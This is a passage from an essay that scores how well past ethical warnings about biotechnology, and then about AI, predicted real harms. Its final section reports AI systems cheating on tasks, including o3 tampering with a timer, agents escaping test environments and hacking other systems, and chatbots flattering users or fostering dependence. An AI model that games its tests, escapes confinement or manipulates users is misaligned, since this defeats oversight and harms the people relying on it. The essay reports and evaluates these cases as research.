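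By then biologists had begun to build embryo-like structures from stem cells. In March 2017 John Aach, Jeantine Lunshof, Eswar Iyer and George Church warned in the journal *eLife* that such structures could fall outside the limit. Without fertilisation, there is no first day from which to count to 14. The primitive streak works as a stopping point because a natural embryo always forms it before nerves, but an engineered structure might skip the streak and still develop nerve tissue. Aach's group therefore proposed basing limits on morally important features, such as the ability to feel pain.

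In 2023, Magdalena Żernicka-Goetz's team in Cambridge and Jacob Hanna's at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported growing models from human stem cells that resembled embryos that had implanted in the womb. Hanna's models looked much like 14-day-old embryos, with an early yolk sac and the beginnings of a placenta, and made enough hormone to turn a pregnancy test positive. Neither team's models had a brain or a beating heart, and only a few per cent of the cell clusters developed properly.

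The ISSCR, the stem cell society that had warned about unproven treatments in 2008, had started to prepare well before this. Its 2016 guidelines recommended special review for embryo-like structures that might be able to become an organism. Koplin and Savulescu pointed out that this wording did not cover brain organoids because they could never become organisms, even if they could become conscious.

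In 2021 the society required specialist review for models that included the supporting tissues, such as those that form the placenta, and banned putting any model into a womb. It also dropped its absolute ban on growing real embryos past 14 days. Such proposals could now be reviewed case by case after public discussion. In 2025 it extended review to all three-dimensional embryo models. Researchers must now give a scientific reason for making one and decide in advance when they will stop. They may not grow a model to the point where it could survive outside a womb.

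It is hard to say how much of this came from the 2017 article, since the society was already working on the problem. The society's guidelines are voluntary, and national laws vary. Australia's regulator decided in 2021 that one early type of model counted as an embryo. British law on embryos does not clearly cover the models, and *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* mentions a continuing debate about whether it should. Still, Aach's group wrote six years before the most advanced models appeared, and scientists had stricter rules in place by then. It helped that the warning pointed to a flaw in an existing rule and that anyone with a microscope could look for the relevant features.

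### The score

| Harm | Who warned of it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brain organoids become conscious or feel pain | Farahany and Greely, 2018 | Undecided |
| Human brain tissue changes what an animal can think or suffer | Greene and colleagues, 2005; Farahany and Greely, 2018 | Undecided |
| Donors' cells go into uses the donors never imagined | Farahany and Greely, 2018 | Hit, narrowly |
| Exaggerated claims mislead the public | Pașca and colleagues, 2022 | Hit, but late |
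| Companies sell human neurons for computing with no check on their use | No prominent warning known | Miss |
| Embryo models escape the 14-day limit | Aach and colleagues, 2017 | Hit |
| Embryo models develop the ability to feel pain | Aach and colleagues, 2017 | Undecided |

Time alone may not show whether the warning about organoid suffering was right. An organoid that suffered might look the same as one that did not, so the question will stay open until someone finds a test that most researchers trust.

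Early warnings about consent were correct only in a narrow sense, because no donor is known to have complained about a particular use. Pașca and other specialists warned about language in *Nature* in 2022, rejecting terms such as "mini-brain", which journalists had been using since 2013. The early warnings did not predict the sale of neurons, but this failure is mild so far, since nobody has shown that the sales have hurt anyone.

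The last warning could eventually count as one that averted harm. The rules have changed, but scientists cannot yet grow a human embryo model with a working nervous system, so there has been no harm for the limits to prevent.

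## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below lists the 42 verdicts from the eight cases. The delay is the time between the first prominent warning and the first clear case of the harm. Many dates are approximate because most of these harms have no exact starting point.

| Case | Problem | Prominent warning | What happened | Verdict | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
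| Recombinant DNA | Ordinary cloning spreads dangerous bacteria | 1974 | Nothing, after decades of routine cloning | False alarm | – |
| Recombinant DNA | Cloned toxin genes or dangerous pathogens' DNA cause disease | 1974 | No known disaster, but strict precautions continue | Undecided | – |
| Recombinant DNA | Governments make weapons by gene splicing | 1975 | Soviet programme, acknowledged in 1992 | Hit, narrowly | Unknown |
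| Recombinant DNA | Commercial rivalry makes biologists secretive | None | Began with patents from 1974 | Miss | – |
| Gene therapy | Treatment leads to enhancement or heritable changes | 1982 | Neither has grown out of an approved treatment | Undecided | – |
| Gene therapy | Inserted DNA causes disease | 1982 | Leukaemia in treated boys, 2002 | Hit | 20 |
| Gene therapy | Commercial interests compromise researchers | 1982 | Gelsinger's trial, 1999 | Hit, narrowly | 17 |
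| Gene therapy | The immune system attacks the virus | Mid-1990s | Gelsinger's death, 1999 | Hit, but late | About 4 |
| Gene therapy | Profit decides who gets treatment | 1980 | Zynteglo leaves Germany after price talks fail, 2021 | Hit, narrowly | About 40 |
| Gene therapy | Companies abandon treatments that work | None | Several cases by 2025 | Miss | – |
| Embryos | Editing makes uneven or unplanned changes | 2015 | Edited twins, 2018 | Hit | 3 |
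| Embryos | Those changes make children ill | 2015 | No independent examination | Undecided | – |
| Embryos | Someone starts a pregnancy too soon | 2015 | He Jiankui's experiment, 2018 | Hit, narrowly | 3 |
| Embryos | A scientist forges approval while colleagues stay silent | None | The same experiment | Miss | – |
| Embryos | Outcry holds back editing in patients | 2015 | First approvals, 2023 | False alarm | – |
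| Embryos | Editing spreads from disease to enhancement | 2015 | No established medical use yet | Undecided | – |
| Embryos | Parents choose traits by genetic engineering | 1982 | They test embryos instead | Different route | About 40 |
| Embryos | Parents choose traits by testing embryos | 1980s and 1990s | First child from polygenic screening, 2020 | Hit | About 30 |
| Stem cells | Cloning injures children | 1997 | No confirmed cloned child | Undecided | – |
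| Stem cells | Research cloning leads to cloned babies | 2002 | No confirmed cloned child | False alarm | – |
| Stem cells | Researchers exploit women for eggs | 2002 | Hwang's laboratory, by 2004 | Hit, narrowly | About 2 |
| Stem cells | A celebrated scientist invents results | None | Hwang's papers, 2004 and 2005 | Miss | – |
| Stem cells | Clinics sell unproven injections | None in time | Trade under way by the early 2000s | Miss | – |
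| Brain stimulation | Some patients become manic or reckless | Mid-2000s | Doctors' reports from 1999 | Hit, narrowly | Harm came first |
| Brain stimulation | Drastic personality change is common | From the mid-2000s | Studies do not find it | False alarm | – |
| Brain stimulation | Patients lose their sense of who they are | 2010 | Few researchers have asked | Undecided | – |
| Brain stimulation | Exaggerated warnings deter patients | 2020 | Nobody has counted | Undecided | – |
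| Implants | Trial participants lose a device that helps | 2018 | Dobelle project, 2005; NeuroVista, 2013 | Hit, but late | Harm came first |
| Implants | A company stops supporting an approved device | None known | Second Sight, 2020 | Miss | – |
| Implants | Abandonment becomes more common | 2024 | Nobody keeps a count | Undecided | – |
| Mind reading | Courts trust unproven lie tests | 2007 | Conviction in Pune, 2008 | Hit, narrowly | 1 |
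| Mind reading | Machines read thoughts against a person's will | From 2002 | Nobody has shown this | Undecided | – |
| Mind reading | Brain scans reveal private traits | From 2002 | Facebook likes reveal them, 2013 | Different route | About 10 |
| Mind reading | Companies take brain data without proper consent | 2017 | Chilean ruling against Emotiv, 2023 | Hit | About 6 |
| Enhancement | Drugs give an unfair edge and force others to keep up | 2003 | Existing drugs barely help | False alarm | – |
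| Organoids | Organoids become conscious or feel pain | 2018 | No accepted test | Undecided | – |
| Organoids | Human tissue changes an animal's mind | 2005 | No clear evidence | Undecided | – |
| Organoids | Donors' cells go into unimagined uses | 2018 | Neurons on a chip play Pong, 2022 | Hit, narrowly | 4 |
| Organoids | Exaggerated claims mislead the public | 2022 | Talk of "mini-brains" from 2013 | Hit, but late | Harm came first |
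| Organoids | Companies sell neurons with no check on their use | None known | On sale by 2026 | Miss | – |
| Embryo models | Models escape the 14-day limit | 2017 | Advanced models, 2023 | Hit | 6 |
| Embryo models | Models develop the ability to feel pain | 2017 | No working nervous system yet | Undecided | – |

Of the 23 warnings that can be scored, 16 came true (70%). Another 12 are undecided. If embryo selection is counted once, 24 problems arose, and people had prominently warned of 16 of them (67%). Both percentages overstate the forecasters' success. They fall to 57% and 54% without the three late hits, and to 22% and 21% if only the five unqualified hits are counted.

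These percentages are not general success rates, because the eight cases were chosen rather than sampled. All are well known because somebody raised an alarm or something went wrong, so a technology that caused neither alarm nor trouble had no chance of being included. The rows are also not independent, since four come from a single two-page article by Lanphier's group.

No warning earned the verdict "averted harm", although according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, warnings about discriminatory algorithms did avert harm. There are no timing errors either, but the forecasters deserve little credit for that because hardly any of them gave a date.

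### Familiar harms and new ones

Of the 24 problems that arose, 17 came from money, poor consent, weak oversight, dishonesty or a failure to look after patients. Five depended on the new technology itself: leukaemia from inserted genes, immune reactions to viruses, uneven edits in embryos, mania under brain stimulation, and the selection of embryos by genetic score. Biological weapons and embryo models fit neither group well.

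All seven misses belong to the familiar group. By contrast, ten of the 12 undecided warnings concern something new, such as conscious organoids.

The difference is probably smaller than it looks. "Money" and "weak oversight" are such broad categories that a determined reader can find one or the other in almost any scandal. Familiar harms, such as a company going bankrupt, can also happen in any year, while an organoid can't suffer until someone grows one complex enough. The count also ignores severity, so it treats a child's leukaemia the same as an exaggerated headline.

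Still, it is odd that people so often failed to mention the problems they knew best. *Organ Chips and Translational Research* (Jeske 2026) describes the same omission in a field outside the eight cases. Organ chips are small plastic devices in which human cells form organ-like tissue, so researchers can test drugs on the tissue instead of on animals. Ethical discussion has mostly been about consent from cell donors. When the chips first attracted press coverage, a bioethicist told American public radio that the researchers meant well but could not control what others did with the technology.

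Jeske, a sociologist who has followed the field for a decade, is more worried about the researchers' routine choices. They often leave the origin of the cells out of their publications, even when they have recorded it, so readers cannot tell whose bodies the chip represents. Many also have a financial interest in making the chips look promising. These are informed observations, and Jeske gives no figures for either problem. But they suggest that the early warnings missed some problems partly because ethicists looked for danger in later misuse by outsiders and took the developers' ordinary conduct for granted.

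### Right about the harm, wrong about the people

Forecasters were usually better at naming a harm than at saying who would cause it. Critics of research cloning expected poor women to sell their eggs, but Hwang took some from junior scientists in his own laboratory. Neuroethicists expected employers to learn about people's personalities from brain scans, but Facebook likes were enough to reveal them. Baltimore's group worried about countries with lax rules but did not imagine a forged approval. Warnings about abandoned implants assigned duties to the people who run trials, but most of Second Sight's users were customers rather than trial participants.

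These mistakes matter because a rule usually has to name someone, and it does not bind the people it leaves out.

The warnings were no better at predicting when problems would come. The delay between warning and problem, where it can be estimated, ranges from one year for lie tests in court to about 40 years for the price of gene therapy. A legislator who read the religious leaders' letter in 1980 could not have known whether to act that year or decades later.

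There are exceptions. Testart predicted the technique, the clinics and the parents' motives about 30 years ahead. Aach's group identified the exact wording that would fail to cover embryo models.

### The striking and the likely

There is good evidence that attention goes to the most dramatic possibility in brain research, but the evidence for other fields is poor. Journalists covering organoids wrote more about consciousness than ownership, and writers on brain-computer interfaces for older people wrote more about identity than cost. People debated enhancement drugs for years before anyone checked carefully how well the drugs worked.

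Genetics looks different, because the review committee for gene therapy asked mostly practical questions and the two warnings of March 2015 focused on technical failures. The Asilomar organisers deliberately left out the most dramatic topics, but they still gave a new danger more attention than an old one. Grace notes that in 1975 laboratories had hardly begun to deal with similar hazards from natural organisms.

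The stem cell case fits the pattern badly. The argument about embryos did draw attention away from patients, at least for a time, but it wasn't speculative, because scientists were already destroying embryos.

The difference may exist because the geneticists and their committees had to decide on actual proposals, which meant asking about side effects. Neuroethicists mostly had no such duty and could choose their subjects. This is only a guess, and nobody has measured attention in the same way across all eight cases.

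### Does it help to start from an existing experiment?

*Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, argues that bioethics had an advantage over the ethics of nanotechnology. Medicine and biotechnology already existed when bioethicists arrived, so they could apply old methods to old problems. If that advantage is real, warnings about existing techniques should have predicted problems better than warnings about imagined ones.

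The table does not support this in its simple form. All five false alarms concerned techniques that already existed, from bacterial cloning to Ritalin.

Warnings tended to come true when someone had already seen the harm, or an early form of it, on a small scale. Biologists had seen mosaics in four animal species before Lanphier's group wrote about human embryos. Doctors had reported inflammation from adenoviruses before Gelsinger died, and mania from brain stimulation before most ethicists wrote about it. But when Berg's committee called for a moratorium, no cloned bacterium had made anyone ill. The warning about enhancement drugs is an exception. It followed the case of the American pilots, but nobody has documented similar pressure spreading to ordinary workplaces.

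However, the more a warning depends on harm that has already happened, the less it is a forecast, and three warnings in the table came only after people had been affected. The President's Commission had much less evidence when it wrote about misplaced genes in 1982, which makes its warning more impressive, as it came true 20 years later.

### The dispute over speculative ethics

In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science in Darmstadt, gave the best-known argument against ethicists discussing remote possibilities. Writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, he noticed sentences that begin with something merely possible and end with something urgent, so that "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

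His clearest example concerns ageing. One can reasonably say that if a treatment could make people immortal, withholding it might amount to murder. Some enthusiasts drop the "if" and claim that anyone who questions research on ageing today is an accomplice to murder.

Nordmann's second complaint is that ethical concern is scarce, so worrying about immortality takes time away from things that are already happening. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then asked what to do. He doesn't object to strange scenarios in philosophy, where they can help people work out what they value, as long as nobody mistakes them for forecasts.

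His first complaint fits the enhancement debate well, because ethicists asked how schools should distribute the benefits of drugs that were later found to have hardly any. It fits the organoid debate less well, because Farahany, Greely and their colleagues kept their concerns conditional and said that existing tissue was very unlikely to be aware.

The argument that ethicists' attention is scarce is harder to judge. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) point out that time spent on one subject is unavailable for others. But the cases do not show that ethicists who gave up a distant subject would have picked a useful one. Stem cell clinics, for example, multiplied fastest after the embryo dispute had cooled, when ethicists presumably had more time to examine them.

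Nordmann also doubted a forecast for 2020, so his doubt can be checked. Workshop participants had noted that brain-operated spelling devices improved from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. They wrote that at that rate of improvement, the devices might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from operating a device by concentration to communicating thoughts, partly because scientists had not shown that a thought is an object in the brain that a machine could find.

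Nordmann was right about the date, since even T15's speech implant is still slower than normal conversation. But he was too quick to conclude that the approach could not work. The implant's designers built it without a theory of thought, by decoding T15's attempts to speak.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who also wrote about removing implants, criticizes the logic of such warnings in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020). In a "mere possibility argument", someone claims that nobody should take an action because it could lead to something terrible. Hansson accepts that a mere possibility is sometimes reason enough. If a visitor to a weapons factory puts a new pistol to his head as a joke, it is sensible to shout that it may be loaded.

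But anyone can build such an argument for any conclusion. Research on embryo models could lead to tissue that suffers, which suggests scientists should stop, but it could also lead to a cure for infertility, which suggests they should hurry. Both statements are true but incomplete, and the side with more money or passion will produce more of them.

Hansson thinks scientists can dismiss many of these arguments by asking whether the harm is more common where the suspected cause is present, and whether there is a known mechanism by which the cause could produce it. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism fails both tests. He writes that the vaccine might still cause autism only in the sense that ice cream with strawberries might cause it, or that the vaccine might prevent it.

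These questions sort some of the warnings in the table quite well. The mosaic embryos of 2015 had a known mechanism and had appeared in animals. The harm suggested by comparing DBS patients to Phineas Gage had a possible mechanism, but there was no good evidence that it was frequent.

These questions work less well early on, when warnings are supposed to be most useful. Bernard Davis was right in 1974 that cloned bacteria were no danger to the public, but biologists had not yet established the fact he relied on. The questions barely work for organoids, because nobody can measure whether the harm has occurred.

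The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She thought the stakes of a scenario mattered more than whether it was speculative. In a passage that Hansson quotes, she argued that some very unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them is still the best course. Her example was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth.

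The principle is sound, and it also makes the 1974 moratorium defensible as insurance. But applying it requires evidence about how likely the harm is. In her example, physicists could show that the risk was negligible because, as Hansson points out, particles from space with at least as much energy hit the Earth all the time. Without such evidence, any imaginable disaster could be called "unlikely but grave". Almost none of the warnings in the table came with a probability, so nobody could weigh them against each other as Roache recommends.

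Even an accurate warning of an unlikely disaster will usually look like a false alarm, so her critics can't refute her by pointing out that the gravest warnings have not come true.

Others have looked for a middle position. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School proposes that the more an ethicist has to guess about a technology's features, the more the work should stay theoretical. That rule would have prevented some bad advice, but it would also have stopped Aach's group from proposing practical limits for structures it had to guess at because nobody had yet built them. *Researching the future*, by Selin, Lambert and colleagues (2023), repeats the criticism that bioethicists neglect whether a technology is feasible. It proposes that experts write several plausible stories about the future of genome editing, which are not meant as predictions and so can't be scored for accuracy.

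### The critics' own example

The critics of speculation also recommended subjects they considered realistic, often including personality change after deep brain stimulation. In 2007 Nordmann wrote that the treatment works by "performing very small lobotomies" and evoked remote-controlled humans. That is misleading, because doctors can switch the treatment off. Two years later Nordmann and Rip listed changes of mood and personality among the issues ethicists were overlooking. In 2014 Frederic Gilbert and a colleague similarly contrasted fictional mind control with real changes in patients' identity.

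Four years later, after reviewing the evidence, Gilbert called the same concern a bubble. Two years after that, Hansson cited Gilbert's review and said personality changes seem rare in current use, but he still called the worry legitimate. He thought it applied to future treatments that stimulate other parts of the brain, because tumour surgery and other operations are known to alter personality.

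That position is fair, but it shows that a warning can concern a technology close to clinical use and still have little evidence behind it. The critics had confirmed that the technology existed but had not checked how often the harm occurred.

### When people change their minds about what counts as harm

Calling a warning a "hit" assumes that people still regard the outcome as bad, which they may not. Rueda, Segers and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory gaps challenge the public governance of heritable human genome editing*, write that people who live with a technology in the future may judge it differently from people today. Sometimes the technology itself changes people's views, as when the contraceptive pill altered sexual morals and ventilators led doctors and lawmakers to redefine death.

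In vitro fertilisation (IVF), which is not one of the eight cases, is the best example. In 1971 Leon Kass, who later chaired President Bush's bioethics council, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that doctors could not ethically begin using IVF, because they could not know whether it injured children until some had been born, and those children could not consent to the experiment. The theologian Paul Ramsey made much the same argument a year later. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who were developing the technique, partly because it doubted that IVF was safe.

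Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born healthy in July 1978. More than ten million IVF children have been born since, and most are healthy. Researchers have found somewhat higher rates of premature birth and birth defects among them. Some of the increase comes from the parents' infertility, and many of the premature births happened because clinics often transferred several embryos at once. The warning that IVF would frequently cause serious injury was wrong, though a milder warning would have been right.

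Opinion of IVF also changed. Edwards won a Nobel Prize in 2010, and in a 2024 Gallup poll, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable. Only 49% said the same about destroying leftover embryos, and the Catholic Church still rejects IVF altogether.

The health of children born through IVF is evidence against Kass's argument about safety. But people can get used to something wrong, so the popularity of IVF is not evidence against anyone's moral argument. Rueda and colleagues make this point themselves, and they take no side on whether heritable editing is permissible.

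Judging whether some early warnings about IVF came true as harms requires a moral view. James Watson predicted in 1971 that IVF would lead to surrogate mothers and eventually to human cloning. Surrogacy did follow, but some countries ban paying surrogates while others treat paid surrogacy as an ordinary service, so the outcome he predicted counts as a harm in some places and a benefit in others.

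The same could happen to a few rows of the table. If most parents in 2060 regard genetic scores for embryos as common prudence, Testart will seem to have correctly predicted something harmless. It is much harder to imagine people approving of forged consent or injections that blind patients. Rueda and colleagues note that values such as safety and fairness have lasted through most of history. For less stable judgements, they suggest laws that expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew them, so that a temporary ban does not become permanent through neglect.

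### How often do regulators act on a false alarm?

Opponents of early regulation often say that it mostly guards against imaginary dangers, and the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes an attempt to count such cases. The first volume, published in 2001, had described only hazards that governments ignored for too long. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake but received none they could use.

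In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction. They compared each case with reviews from international bodies or national agencies, or from scientific journals if there were none. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", or 67%, that the risk did not exist.

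| Result | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

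The other three false alarms were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize against a blight that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution.

The low count of four false alarms in 88 cases depends heavily on the definition, which includes only cases where regulators acted. The autism scare was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but it is not among the four because governments never restricted the vaccine. The 32 uncertain cases could also be reclassified. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. If every uncertain case turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted in all of them, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41%.

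The cases are also not a random sample, because they come mainly from a few books by people who thought regulators were too cautious. The count is good evidence that those writers were often wrong, but weak evidence about regulation in general.

It also poorly fits the five false alarms among the eight cases, because these are warnings rather than regulations. Whether the warnings about genetically modified organisms were a false alarm depends on who is judging. Hansen and Tickner put these organisms among the uncertain cases. Hansson, writing seven years later, considers the fear of them long refuted and uses it as an example of an alarm that persists despite the evidence against it. They may partly have different organisms in mind. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of the 2025 Asilomar meeting, points out that the scientists of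 1975 largely equated safety with physical containment. Decades of safe cloning in laboratories provide little evidence about the safety of crops planted outdoors.

The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can hurt people. After one soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was at least five times as common among the vaccinated as among everyone else, and the government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits. One of its scientific advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu returned. The head of the responsible agency thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

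## What the record implies for forecasting ethical problems of AI

AI has a shorter record than biotechnology, but several well-known warnings about it are now old enough to score by the same rules.

### Driverless cars and biased algorithms

For years the most famous ethical problem in AI was whether a driverless car that could not stop in time should hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed nearly 2,000 Americans for *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Science*, 2016). Most approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more people but did not want to ride in one. A later website collected about 40 million decisions about similar dilemmas from people around the world.

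Driverless cars have since killed and injured people, but no known investigation has found one that faced this choice. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise dragged a woman about six metres in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not given regulators a full account of what happened.

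Warnings about discrimination were more accurate. In 2014 a White House report warned that automated decisions could undermine civil rights protections in housing, credit and employment. Legal scholars soon explained that a program that learns from past decisions can learn the prejudice in them, or rely on a stand-in for race, such as a postcode.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues reported in *Science* that a program American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care passed over many Black patients who needed it. The program used each patient's predicted future costs as a measure of illness, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

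### Fake news, companionship and cheating

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user typed. The company withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Two graduate students published their own version that August, and no widespread misuse followed. OpenAI released the full model in November.

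Better models later produced large numbers of machine-written articles. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found 49 sites filled mostly with such articles by May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. OpenAI was right about the harm but wrong about its timing, because it expected the harm from a model too weak to cause it. None of the 42 biomedical verdicts was a timing error.

It is less clear whether machine-written propaganda can swing elections. Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner warned in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023 that it threatened democracy, but researchers found little sign that it affected the many national elections of 2024. However, an experiment with nearly 77,000 British participants, published in *Science* in 2025, found that chatbots could shift people's political opinions in conversation, so it is too soon to call the warning a false alarm.

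The warning about emotional dependence is much older. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a simple program that imitated a therapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he wrote that brief contact with it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The sociologist Sherry Turkle raised similar concerns about companion robots in 2011. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, advised that people's relationships with AI assistants should not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". It was published two months after a 14-year-old boy in Florida, who had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide.

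In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

A year later, on 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their claim that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. The states also allege dangerous emotional dependence, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents.

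OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. All the allegations may predate the version for teenagers that it introduced in August, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations yet. The dependence is well documented, but it is much harder to show that a chatbot caused a particular death.

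The states also argue that the harms were foreseeable. An old warning that failed to change a product may therefore still help a court decide whether the product's maker should have foreseen the harm.

The last group of warnings is about systems that cheat. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess, and so could earn the reward by switching off its camera. Others had described similar problems, and real systems now behave this way. In June 2025 the testing organisation METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, for instance, it sometimes tampered with the timer.

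More serious incidents followed. In July 2026 people discovered that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, had hacked into another AI company. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month. Both had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an advanced AI might escape confinement, though he was mainly concerned about systems far more capable than people.

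| Harm | Who warned of it | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars must choose whom to kill | Bonnefon and colleagues, 2016 | No known case | False alarm |
| Algorithms discriminate | White House, 2014 | Several documented cases | Hit |
| Text generators mass-produce fake news and spam | OpenAI, 2019 | Common since about 2023 | Timing error |
| Machine-written propaganda swings elections | Kreps and Kriner, 2023 | No clear effect | Undecided |
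| People become emotionally dependent on chatbots | Weizenbaum, 1976; Turkle, 2011 | Documented by OpenAI; states are suing | Hit |
| Systems cheat on their tasks and tests | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Documented by testers | Hit |
| AI agents escape confinement | Bostrom, 2014 | Disclosed by two companies | Hit, narrowly |

Four of the six warnings that can be scored came true, but these are famous examples, and another choice of warnings could give a different result. Because the table starts from warnings, it also cannot include problems that nobody warned about.

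### Lazar's defence of looking ahead

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that anticipatory ethics suits AI particularly well. He thinks such work is most useful under four conditions:

- Technical progress is rapid.
- Little time may pass between a discovery and its widespread use.
- The outcome could be very good or very bad.
- People can influence the outcome beforehand.

Lazar considers the speed of adoption the most disputed of these. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that new technologies often take a long time to become working products. Lazar replies that companies need only a software update to put a new model into products that billions of people already use. He also thinks ethicists have more influence over AI than over medicine, because they can help decide how an AI system behaves but cannot adjust a drug's side effects.

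Lazar asks ethicists to stay within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI and society. He does not want them to predict how everything will turn out. Within that horizon, an ethicist asks what dangers and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems gained some new ability. For example, agents that can act alone for long periods will enter an economy dominated by a few large platforms, so they will probably concentrate power further. Lazar presents this as one pressure among many.

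Lazar's approach has a clear advantage over much earlier work because it makes ethicists examine companies and laws as well as machines. Most of the problems that biomedical ethicists missed came from companies and weak oversight. But a warning in this form is almost impossible to prove wrong. If power does not become more concentrated, Lazar can say that other pressures were stronger. Ethicists could fix this by attaching a probability to each "if" statement and scoring the ones whose condition came true.

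Lazar suspects that even AI that transforms nearly every part of society falls within the forecasting horizon. He expects it to resemble current systems and come from the same companies, though he accepts that experts disagree. The harder problem is that the method relies on society staying roughly the same, and such AI would change it.

### Did early work on discrimination reduce the harm?

Lazar's main example of success is algorithmic discrimination. He argues that it has done less damage than readers of the early research might have feared, because researchers exposed the biases, proposed remedies and opposed the worst systems. If he is right, this harm was averted, which was not the verdict on any of the biomedical warnings. Testing his claim requires evidence of what would have happened without the researchers' work.

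Such evidence exists for programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from three companies. The worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower.

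Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's was wrong about 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and that of Kairos, a smaller company, about 22.5%. These two companies serve as a rough control group. If general technical progress had caused the improvement at the companies in the first audit, Amazon's and Kairos's programs should have improved too, so the bad publicity was probably the cause.

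However, this was an audit of products already on sale, which is easier than forecasting. Nor does a better test score show that fewer people were harmed. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a face recognition program picked out his photograph. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of higher risk.

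Nobody has measured the total harm from biased algorithms or estimated what it would have been without the early research. If the harm has been smaller than expected, the early writers may have prevented some of it, or they may have overestimated it. Lazar's claim is well supported for one kind of product and plausible for the rest.

### What carries over from biology

Biomedical products reach people slowly. About 350 people received Second Sight's retinal implants, and surgeons took decades to implant brain stimulators in 150,000 patients. A chatbot can reach far more people in a day. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them excessively, then withdrew the update within days. The fault spread almost at once, but fixing it required no surgery. Collingridge's dilemma is milder for software that a company runs on its own computers, but not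 for models that anyone can download, because no company can recall the copies.

Medicine also has trials and licences. They did not save Jesse Gelsinger, but they required researchers to report side effects, and NIH could later find out how many reports were missing. Most chatbots reach the public without anything like a clinical trial. The eight states had to rely on general consumer protection laws after the alleged harm had happened. AI warnings are also harder to score because nobody has to count the injuries.

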